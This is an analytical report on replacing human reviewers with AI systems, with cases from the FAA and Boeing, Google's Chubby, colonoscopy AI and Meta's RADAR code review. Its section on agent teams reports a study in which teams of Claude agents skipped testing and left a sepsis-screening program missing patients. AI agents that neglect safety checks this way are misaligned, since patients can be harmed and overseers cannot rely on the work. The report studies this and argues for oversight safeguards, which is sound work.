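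The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. A faulty update to the drafting system could produce 40 wrong refusals in one morning, all for the same reason. If failures cluster in bad weeks, the insurer has a sample of eight weeks, not 16,000 decisions. Eight is too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%, so eight clean weeks are compatible with nearly one week in three being bad.

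### Alternation at Boeing

In alternation, the two sides take turns making the real decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used this design before handing a safety check back to Boeing.

A new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, issued at the end of production, to confirm that it is safe to operate. The FAA can issue the certificate itself or authorise a group of the manufacturer's employees to do so. The agency stopped letting Boeing's group certify the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

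FAA officials first asked to return the task in August 2023. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined that request in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The official who drafted the request had seen a steady improvement in Boeing's aircraft. But in that official's own data, the number of problems per final 737 inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more per inspection between December 2020 and July 2023. The increase could reflect stricter inspectors or worse aircraft, but it is hard to interpret as improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out in January 2024.

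From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the agency. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings over the previous eight months had been comparable whichever side issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types on 20 July and said that its own inspections and audits of production would continue.

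The design makes it hard to mistake a slow trend for a difference between the inspectors, because any gradual improvement at the factory would have affected both sets of weeks about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had consistently recorded half as many faults as the FAA's, the difference should have appeared in the records.

However, each side certified different aircraft. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) calls these "parallel inspections", but in a parallel run both sides would have inspected every plane, revealing each one that only one side faulted. Because the sides alternated, we can only compare their totals, which can match even when each side misses different faults. Neither total includes faults that both sides would miss.

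Similar findings are also weaker evidence that two inspectors are equally careful when the aircraft have few faults, because even a much less careful inspector would miss little. The FAA put more of its inspectors on the production line when the alternation began, so mechanics may have corrected more faults before the final check. Planted faults would show which inspector was more careful, but hiding one in an airliner about to carry passengers would be unsafe.

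Both sides knew about the comparison. Boeing had good reason to be careful in its own weeks, because it might have lost the task after a poor result and it knew that the FAA's inspectors would be back within days. The eight months therefore show what Boeing's inspectors could do under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what those inspectors will do in 2028, when production is behind schedule and nobody is comparing alternate weeks.

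FAA managers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that Boeing's authorised employees are most likely to come under pressure at the final inspection, since the certificate is the last step before delivery. When Boeing ran the inspections, it could present a plane at any time, and its inspectors might not have long enough to examine it. After the FAA took over, it required Boeing to schedule inspections, which helped the FAA manage its inspectors' workload and protected them from being rushed. This kind of protection can disappear when a task changes hands, and the FAA's announcement that it was returning inspections to Boeing does not mention it.

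Eight months is also too short to measure the rate of rare disasters. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 a month over the preceding year. At those rates, Boeing probably certified fewer than 200 of these aircraft in its half of the eight months. Even if none of 200 had a dangerous fault, by the rule of 3/*n* the true fault rate could be as high as 1.5%, far more than airlines or passengers would accept. The case for returning the task to Boeing therefore also needs other evidence, such as the FAA's audits of the factory.

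The insurer could let the second system decide every other week. It should count complaints by the week of the decision, because a customer refused in March may not write until April. It should also watch for claims handlers who hold awkward cases for the auditors' weeks, which would leave the system with the easy ones. Choosing the order of the weeks at random, and announcing each only on its Monday morning, makes that harder.

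### Non-inferiority margins

"Comparable" needs a definition before the results arrive. Medical researchers, including those studying AI in breast screening, usually define it as non-inferiority. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, and call this amount the margin. The treatment is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin.

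Suppose the insurer's auditors catch 340 of their 400 planted errors (85%) and the second system catches 336 of its 400 (84%). The difference, with its 95% interval, is

0.84 − 0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ −0.01 ± 0.05

The second system could be anywhere from six percentage points worse than the auditors to four points better, so it passes with a margin of ten points but fails with a margin of five. If the managers had planted 1,600 errors for each side and found the same percentages, the interval would have run from 3.5 points worse to 1.5 points better, and the system would have passed with either margin.

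A non-inferiority rule is stricter than asking whether the difference is statistically significant. A test with 20 planted errors would rarely find a significant difference between a good checker and a mediocre one, so the managers could run a small test and claim that the two were equal. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small test gives a wide confidence interval, so the replacement fails.

A margin is easier to judge as a number of people. If the drafting system gets 40 letters a week wrong, a margin of five percentage points allows up to two more wrong letters a week, or about 100 a year. Whether saving 240 hours of auditors' time a week justifies those extra errors is a decision about customers and money. A statistician can work out how many planted errors the test needs, but has no special authority to set the margin.

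The manager who promised the saving, the system's supplier and the auditors should not set the margin, because each gains from a particular answer. Ghanem assigns such thresholds to an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the outcome and is organisationally independent of the team that builds or runs the models. At the insurer, a director responsible for the treatment of customers might set the margin after hearing from the complaints team, which knows how a wrong refusal affects somebody with a flooded house. The director should write the margin down before anyone sees a result.

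The FAA's experience shows why the date matters. When the DOT Office of Inspector General asked for its criteria for returning certification to Boeing, the FAA said they existed but could not produce them. The Inspector General recommended setting specific, measurable criteria before returning certification, including some from the FAA team that oversaw Boeing's certifying group, and the FAA agreed. In its July 2026 announcement, the FAA described the findings as comparable but gave no numerical limit on how much they could differ.

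The insurer should also compare each new system with the auditors' original results, not just with the system it replaces. Otherwise it could accept a system five points worse than the auditors, then two years later a cheaper one five points worse than that, and lose ten points without either system failing a test. But the insurer may not need to match the auditors' results in full. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on setting targets for online services, advises against basing a target on current performance without further thought, because doing so may commit a team to heroic efforts that users do not need. If the auditors' last few points come from rereading claims worth £15, the director might reasonably accept losing those points.

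### Trial absence and the Chubby outages

A trial absence is a planned, short and reversible withdrawal of the reviewers to see what fails. The best-known precedent involves Chubby, a Google service that programs on many computers use to coordinate, for example to agree which of them is in charge of a task. *Site Reliability Engineering*, the Google book that contains the chapter on targets, describes what happened when Chubby worked too well.

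Chubby exceeded its availability target for so long that other teams began to assume it would never fail, and they built services that could not work without it. When Chubby did go down, those services went down too, and people using Google's products noticed. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) states the general rule that a service is only as available as the things it depends on.

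Google's engineers responded by keeping Chubby from greatly exceeding its availability target. If real failures had not used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, they took the service down on purpose. A team that had come to rely on Chubby without saying so soon discovered its dependence, while the engineers were ready and could switch the service back on. The outage can be short, since a hypothetical target of 99.99% would permit only about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

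The outages are a deliberate response to the problem that Hyrum's law describes. Google adds that without a published target, users form their own expectations. Most review teams have no such target. Nobody has told the insurer's complaints team how quickly an auditor should answer a question, so the team now expects an answer within the hour.

For a trial absence, the insurer could send all six auditors to a course in another town for two days. The second system reads the drafts, and any refusal above a set amount waits for the auditors' return. The auditors leave their phones behind, and a colleague answers their line and writes down who called, what they wanted and what they did instead. Those notes are probably the most valuable result, because a call about something missing from the duty register reveals an undocumented duty. The managers should agree beforehand who can end the test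 and on what grounds.

Telling everyone the date makes the test safer but less informative, because the complaints team will ask its questions the day before. The insurer could instead announce that an absence will happen some time in the next two months without naming the day. A gentler version follows another of Google's suggestions, to slow a service down deliberately. The auditors stay at their desks but answer other teams' questions only in writing and after a day's delay. The people who complain will be those who can't wait that long.

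Even a well-run absence will reveal less than a Chubby outage. A customer who receives a wrong refusal may accept it, so two days without complaints would not prove that nobody depends on the auditors.

### When a trial absence is unacceptable

A hospital should not run this test by removing its only check on a dangerous drug, because a patient could die. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a week later, with an apology and interest, but that does little for a customer who slept in a freezing house that week. The insurer should therefore leave urgent claims out of the test or keep an auditor on them.

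If harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts, nobody will know when to stop the test. Suppose a wrong decision about subsidence becomes visible only when a wall cracks two years later. Managers who planned to call the auditors back at the first sign of trouble would not see one until long after the test had ended. Seeded faults and parallel running suit such decisions better, because they reveal errors before anyone acts on them.

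The law may also forbid removing reviewers, even for a test. Ghanem notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, intervene and halt them. An organisation that sends away the only people able to do this may break the law during the test. Licences and contracts can contain similar requirements. The FAA and Boeing could take turns because the rules let the FAA delegate certification, but they could not have let aircraft leave the factory uncertified for a week.

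If a full absence isn't possible, managers can often test a partial one. One of the six auditors can go away, or all six can stop answering questions from other departments while still reading every draft. A partial absence may show little, because the remaining auditors will cover for whoever is missing.

### What short tests miss

The auditors are still employed during all of these tests, so their colleagues can still ask them for help. In the weeks that use the second system, a handler puzzled by an exclusion will call an auditor as usual, and the result will look as though the system had worked without the auditor's help. If the auditors answered 60 questions from other teams during a test, the test has not shown what happens without auditors. The insurer can log these calls or forbid them, but a ban won't stop people from asking auditors in person.

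Deterrence can fade too slowly for a short test to detect. Suppose local garages keep their repair estimates honest partly because an insurer's auditor sometimes rings to query one. They will not inflate their prices in the first week without calls, because they do not yet know the calls have stopped. If we assume, for illustration, that the deterrent effect halves every six months, the insurer will have lost about a fifth of it by the end of an eight-week test, and only a tenth on average over the eight weeks. Inflated estimates that will eventually cost £500,000 a year would then add only about £8,000 over the whole test, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The insurer cannot measure the real half-life in eight weeks. It can only keep comparing estimates with those from before the change for a year or two afterwards.

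The loss of training takes even longer to show. Handlers who learned their work from the auditors will not forget it during a test, and those who would have learned it next year have not been hired yet. The auditors' skill may also decline once they read fewer drafts, which matters if the plan is to call them back when the machine fails. Ghanem recommends scheduling practice without the machine and regularly measuring how many planted errors each person catches unaided. If the insurer moves its auditors to other jobs and repeats the planted-error test every six months, it can see how long it could realistically call them back.

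The test will usually miss rare emergencies. If a major storm comes on average once every two years, an eight-week run has about a 7% chance of including one. The insurer can replay the claims from the last storm, at the speed at which they arrived, to see how the second system handles three times the usual number. This tests how well the system reads claims under pressure, but it doesn't reproduce the storm's other effects, such as garages that stop answering and handlers who have been awake since four, or show when staff rely on an auditor who knows from the last storm which loss adjuster has a generator.

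## Reassigning the duties and withdrawing in stages

Suppose the insurer's second AI system does well enough in the tests for the managers to go ahead. They know of 30 duties that the auditors perform, and must decide what happens to each before any auditor leaves. A duty can go to software, go to a named person elsewhere in the company, stay with a smaller review team, or end.

### Four fates of a duty

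Software suits duties that somebody can specify in advance and check afterwards. After the tests, reading routine drafts is one of them. Some duties don't need AI. For example, requiring a repair estimate before customers can submit a claim form would prevent most of the auditors' calls about missing estimates. Software keeps working at night and during a storm, but it can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of letters, so the duty register should still name a person responsible for its results.

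A named person is a better choice when a duty depends on judgement or on knowing colleagues, such as explaining a vaguely worded policy to a claims handler. That person needs enough time and authority for the duty, and the information the auditors had. Without these, the new owner may hold back, as council auditors reportedly did after the Audit Commission closed.

Other duties depend on reading claims regularly, so they should stay with a smaller review team. An auditor who reads letters all week notices when three of them cite the same exclusion, which a manager who looks at claims twice a year would probably miss. A team may also be necessary where the law requires a human decision or where the reviewer must be independent of the person who handled the claim.

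Giving the team only the leftover duties is risky. Bainbridge warned that designers who automate everything they can may leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. The insurer's remaining auditors might see only the strangest claims and, like the newspaper's remaining editors, get no practice on ordinary work.

Finally, the managers can drop a duty. Suppose the auditors initial every paper file for an outside inspector who stopped visiting in 2019. The register should record who decided to end this, why, and what would make the company reconsider. If a new inspector asks for the initials in two years, the company can quickly find out why the auditors stopped.

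### Diffusion of responsibility

If the register's owner column says "all claims handlers", a handler who sees an odd refusal may assume that a colleague has already told the engineers. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term Darley and Latané used in a 1968 paper on why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency.

A group can be more reliable than one person, even if each member is less likely to act. Suppose a handler working alone would report the refusal nine times in ten. Eight handlers who decide independently do worse only if each one's chance of reporting it is below about 25%, since at 25% the chance that none of them reports it is 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.1. In a real office, though, the decisions are not independent, because people tend to ignore what they see their colleagues ignore. A shared duty is also easy to postpone in a busy week, and no one person has to explain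 why it was not done.

Teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) on the same jobs. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

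One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

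With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. According to another AI model's review of the transcripts, Mythos Preview's teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it.

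The researchers then tried telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having agents review one another's work, but neither reliably closed the gap. It worked better when the project manager named one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and also wrote a document setting out what the system had to do to be safe. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for the sepsis job and for a second job, which was recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation.

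| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Naming a lead was not always enough. In the news job, the lead's effect could be distinguished from chance only when the team also had the document. Diffusion of responsibility also explains the sepsis result better than the news result. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis job but only 16% in the news job. Even the 84% does not prove that these behaviours caused the advantage, because the researchers observed them but did not control them.

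Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and people may respond differently, but the study supports giving each duty a single owner who knows its purpose and has the authority to act. At the insurer, the drafting system and the second system each do a limited task, so the head of claims should be responsible for whether the final letters are right. A deputy can cover holidays if the two agree on the dates in advance.

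### What the insurer saves

The managers go through the register and reach these decisions:

| Fate | Duties | Hours of people's time a week | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 14 | 0 | Checking routine drafts |
| Named people | 9 | 30 | A senior claims handler explains policy wording (10 hours) |
| Smaller review team | 3 | 40 | Auditors decide the hardest claims (12 hours) |
| Dropped | 4 | 0 | Initialling paper files |

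The review team's other two duties are maintaining the spreadsheet of wrong drafts, which takes 18 hours a week, and looking for patterns across claims, which takes 10. To find examples for the spreadsheet, the auditors will read 200 randomly chosen drafts a week at 5.4 minutes each. The team's 40 hours of work would fill one job, but the insurer divides them between two auditors so that one can cover for the other. Both auditors spend the rest of their week in the complaints team.

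People will still spend 70 hours a week on the auditors' old duties, so the change saves 170 hours, not 240. Even that figure is optimistic, because it leaves out the time engineers will spend maintaining the second system, and the new owners may work more slowly than the auditors did. If the nine duties take their new owners 50% longer, the saving falls by another 15 hours. The senior claims handler also needs to give up 10 hours of existing work.

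The managers should also set aside time for duties they have not found. They estimated from their two searches that about six were missing. The 30 known duties will take 70 hours of people's time, an average of 2.3 hours each, so six more like them would take 14 hours. The managers could therefore promise the board 156 hours in the first year. Estimates of this kind are usually too low, so a cautious manager might double the reserve.

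Someone must be available to use those hours. For the first year, one of the two remaining auditors could take on any duty that is not on the register. The auditors' old telephone number and mailbox would stay open, and she would record each request, deal with it and find it a permanent owner. If few requests arrive, the managers can release the reserve at the end of the year. However, average hours are a poor guide to the importance of rare duties, because a duty that takes ten minutes a year might be the one that stops a bad batch of refusals.

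### Withdrawing in stages

HSE advises companies to phase organisational changes wherever possible and not to cut staff before the necessary preparations are complete. Even a change meant to reduce the workforce usually creates extra work at first, because people have to train the new owners and write procedures. The insurer can start with the drafts where a mistake would do customers the least harm:

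| Stage | Drafts the auditors stop checking one by one | Drafts a week | Reading time freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approvals up to £1,000 | 1,000 | 90 hours |
| 2 | Larger approvals | 600 | 54 hours |
| 3 | Refusals up to £10,000 | 340 | 31 hours |

People still decide the remaining 60, which include refusals above £10,000, urgent claims and drafts that the second system cannot settle. The auditors will spend 12 minutes on each one.

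Auditors should stop reviewing small approvals before they stop reviewing refusals, because wrongly approving a small claim costs the insurer some money, while wrongly refusing one can leave a customer unable to repair a car. The first stage frees more than two auditors' worth of time, but no auditors should leave yet, because they will need that time to train the claims handlers and test the new form. Success with small approvals is weak evidence that review of refusals can end safely, so each stage needs its own test.

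The managers should write down the conditions for starting the next stage before they begin the current one. Otherwise, a manager who is behind schedule can decide that the results so far are good enough. The conditions might be eight weeks without a serious mistake, and four weeks in which the new owners perform their duties without the auditors' help. The Energy Institute's briefing note on organisational change recommends "hold points", at which managers stop to review progress and revise the plan if necessary. If the evidence is unclear at a hold point, the insurer can stay at the same stage for another month.

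### What to measure, and for how long

HSE prefers lead indicators, which measure how well an organisation is controlling a risk, to lag indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. Its lead indicators for industrial sites include overtime and maintenance backlogs. The insurer's could be the share of planted errors that the second system catches and the number of handlers' questions unanswered for more than a day. Upheld complaints are a lag indicator. They matter more to customers, but they rise only after the wrong letters have gone out.

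The insurer has to start measuring before the change to have a baseline. Suppose it upholds 26 complaints in the month after stage 3 begins. If it usually upholds 20 a month and complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation is about √20 ≈ 4.5, so 26 could easily be chance. A figure of 35 would be much harder to explain by chance. Without the earlier figures, the managers could not tell whether 26 was good or bad, and people on each side of the argument could cite it as support.

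The random sample of 200 drafts is another, fairly weak check. If about six wrong letters a week get past the second system, a one-in-ten sample will include one only every week or two. If the second system stops working and all 40 wrong drafts get through, the sample should contain about four a week. Sampling can therefore reveal a collapse within days, but might take many months to show a small decline.

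Some effects appear late, and HSE recommends scheduling reviews for about six months to a year after the change. It suggests that the senior manager championing the change lead them, possibly with independent reviewers. The insurer should include independent reviewers.

Even a year may be too short. English council audits, for example, collapsed only after the Audit Commission's old contracts ran out. The insurer should therefore add a review whenever the new arrangement loses the support of an old one, such as when the supplier's introductory contract expires or the last former auditor leaves the company.

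### Who can reverse the change

HSE tells companies to be ready to reverse a decision if there is evidence of significant risk, "however uncomfortable this might be". Commonwealth Bank had to apologise publicly when it reversed its job cuts, and few managers would want to do the same. The insurer should therefore decide in advance who can order a reversal, and the manager who promised the savings should not be able to block it.

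It should be easier to stop using the second system than to return to it. Either remaining auditor or the head of complaints could hold back a whole category of letters within the hour, without asking permission. The director responsible for the treatment of customers could then order the auditors to resume checking that category by the next working day. Before returning to the second system, the director would have to explain in writing what had gone wrong and why it would not happen again.

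The signals should be specific enough that staff can act on them without debate. The insurer might hold letters if five wrong refusals with the same cause turn up in one day, and go back a stage if upheld complaints exceed 30 a month for two months in a row. These thresholds will sometimes cause false alarms. Delaying 340 letters by a day is a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of catching a fault early, but if pauses happen every week, staff will start to ignore the signals.

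A reversal also requires enough people. Resuming the checks on small refusals takes 31 hours a week, which the two auditors could manage on top of their 40 hours of review work by temporarily leaving the complaints team. Undoing all three stages would take 175 hours, so the insurer would need most of its former auditors. It would also need their old review screen, which an engineer may have deleted to save on maintenance.

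The same plan is useful if the second system's supplier goes bankrupt or triples the price, even if the system itself works perfectly. HSE expects companies that contract out safety-critical work to prepare for the contractor becoming unable or unwilling to do it.

### Why reversal gets harder

The insurer could move the other four auditors to different jobs and plan to call them back if necessary. If each has a 15% chance of leaving the company in any year, a particular auditor has a 61% chance (0.85³) of still being there after three years. The chance that all four will still be there is only 14%.

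Reviewers who stay will be out of practice. Bainbridge argued that operators retrieve what they know about a process efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Experienced operators also need to know the current state of the process, so in some plants they came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An auditor who returns after two years would similarly have to learn which mistakes the current drafting system makes.

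Bainbridge also worried that future operators would have no experience of running a plant by hand, unlike the people monitoring the automated plants of her time. She suggested letting operators control the process for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

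*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had after training. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that required accuracy than on physical tasks and those that depended on speed. Claims auditing is mental work that requires accuracy, so auditors' skills may be among those that fade more. But *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short intervals. The insurer's auditors also have years of experience, while many people in such studies have just learned the task.

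### The colonoscopy studies

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experts get worse at working without AI after they start using it. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date.

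The researchers looked only at examinations without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

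The study has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

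Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. Doctors with more patients might have hurried. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which might partly reflect unusually good results in the first period. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

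In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation. They suggested that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They did not think this was harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserved the skills doctors would need if the tool failed. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis and asked for better trials.

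A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

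Both studies could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. However, their trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting decline, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last period.

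These results apply most directly to the two auditors who will keep reading claims. They suggest that the insurer should check how well the auditors work without the machine, but don't show that a decline is inevitable. All the doctors continued to perform colonoscopies, so neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work, as the other four auditors will.

### Keeping a practising team or rehiring

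Van de Sande and colleagues, like Ghanem, recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off. They also recommend keeping separate records of performance with and without it. The insurer can use its random sample for both purposes if the auditors read the 200 drafts without seeing the second system's verdicts and some of the drafts contain planted errors.

At an invented rate of £40 an hour, the 18 hours a week of sample reading cost about £37,000 a year. This comparison leaves out the team's other 22 hours because somebody has to decide the hardest claims and look for patterns anyway.

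Now suppose the second system fails so badly that the insurer has to go back to human review. Without any practising auditors, it must recruit and train six people at £30,000 each, which takes 26 weeks. Meanwhile, 40 wrong letters a week go out, and each costs £500 to put right. The total is

6 × £30,000 + 26 × 40 × £500 = £700,000

With two practising auditors, the insurer needs only four recruits. The two can start on the riskiest drafts at once and catch half the wrong letters. They can also train the newcomers, so that the team is complete after 16 weeks:

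4 × £30,000 + 16 × 20 × £500 = £280,000

Keeping the auditors in practice costs £37,000 a year and saves £420,000 if a full reversal is needed. It is therefore worth the money if the chance of a full reversal exceeds about 9% a year, or roughly once in 11 years. If each wrong letter costs £100 to correct instead of £500, the saving falls to £132,000 and the chance would have to exceed 28% a year.

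The managers can revise these figures as they learn more. If the second system runs for several years without trouble, they may decide that a full reversal has become unlikely and that 100 drafts a week are enough. They should ask the engineers first, because a smaller sample also gives the engineers fewer test cases.

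## Replacing human review of code

Software companies have begun removing human reviewers in much the same order as the hypothetical insurer, starting with the work where a mistake would do the least harm. Normally, a colleague reviews each change to a program before it is added to the shared code. AI has made changes much faster to write, but people can't read them much faster than before.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the pressure at the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. In one year, the lines of code in each change that a person landed rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for colleagues to read:

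2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

Meanwhile, the share of changes that received a review within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they produced. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

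### How Meta's RADAR system works

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves some code changes without a human reviewer. A change normally has to pass several stages, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a person.

RADAR first sorts changes by author. Human authors must have an eligible job and belong to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns fixing faults in live services. Their changes cannot touch open-source code, code covered by financial reporting rules, or anything that requires additional reviewers.

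The rules for automated changes depend on their source. Some changes come from scripts that make one fully specified edit in many places. People approve each script once, and its changes then skip the later risk score and AI review. Other changes come from RACER, an AI tool that follows prepared instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents (failures in live services) and people rejected or reverted (undid after landing) few of its changes. Meta also limits each runbook to a set number of landed changes per day, from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

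Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Runbooks with strong records can land changes from the safest 50%, other automated sources from the safest 20%, and human authors, by default, from the safest 5%. Each part of Meta can adjust these limits.

A language model then reads the change itself. It sorts the edits into safe kinds, such as adding tests or removing dead code, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The company's automatic checks must also give acceptable results.

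An approved automated change still waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it, although the author can still ask for a reviewer.

The 60-day record is a sensible condition, but it is weaker evidence than it may sound. By the rule of 3/*n*, a runbook that has landed 1,000 changes without an incident could still cause an incident once in every 333 changes. At the highest cap of 2,000 changes a day, that would be six incidents a day, which is a good reason to keep the caps low at first. Meta can also pause a source as soon as it causes trouble.

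### What the results measure

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it landed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that such automation can relieve the shortage of reviewers without compromising safety.

However, these ratios do not measure the effect of removing review, because Meta chose the changes for their low risk. The paper illustrates the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if everyone reviewed both groups equally well:

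(0.6 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.9) = 13.5

The other stages also select for safety. The incident rate of RADAR's changes could even have risen when people stopped reviewing them. Suppose these changes used to cause one incident per 100,000 changes and now cause two, while other changes cause 100. Ending review would have doubled their incident rate, but it would still be one fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

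The paper also calculates both rates out of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of these went to human reviewers, but any that never landed could not have caused an incident, so counting them lowers the rates. If none of them landed, and the comparison rates count only landed changes, RADAR's rates per landed change would still be low, with an incident rate about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes and a revert rate just over half.

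A footnote bears more directly on the effect of review. Experts examined every incident by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means the experts judged that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. But Adams and colleagues do not say how many incidents there were or whether the experts knew which changes RADAR had approved. If there were ten incidents, finding none would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with reviewers catching up to 26% of such faults (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Meta could test the experts' judgement by putting the original changes into the queues of reviewers who had not heard about the incidents.

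The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must be a ratio written as a percentage. RADAR's changes took about 77% less time if human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% less if human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long. Part of the difference may again come from selection, because people can also review simple changes quickly.

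Meta raised the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they give revert and incident rates only for the periods before and after the increase combined. The changes added by the higher limit could have been somewhat more dangerous without much effect on the combined rates.

A randomized experiment would be more informative. Meta could send a random sample of the changes RADAR has approved to human reviewers before landing them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one incident per 100,000 changes to two, the experiment would need about 2.4 million changes in each group. Even at 15,000 landings a day, roughly RADAR's peak, that would take about ten months. Meta could learn something much sooner by counting how often the reviewers asked for an important correction, or by planting faults in both groups.

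### Reviewers' other duties at Meta

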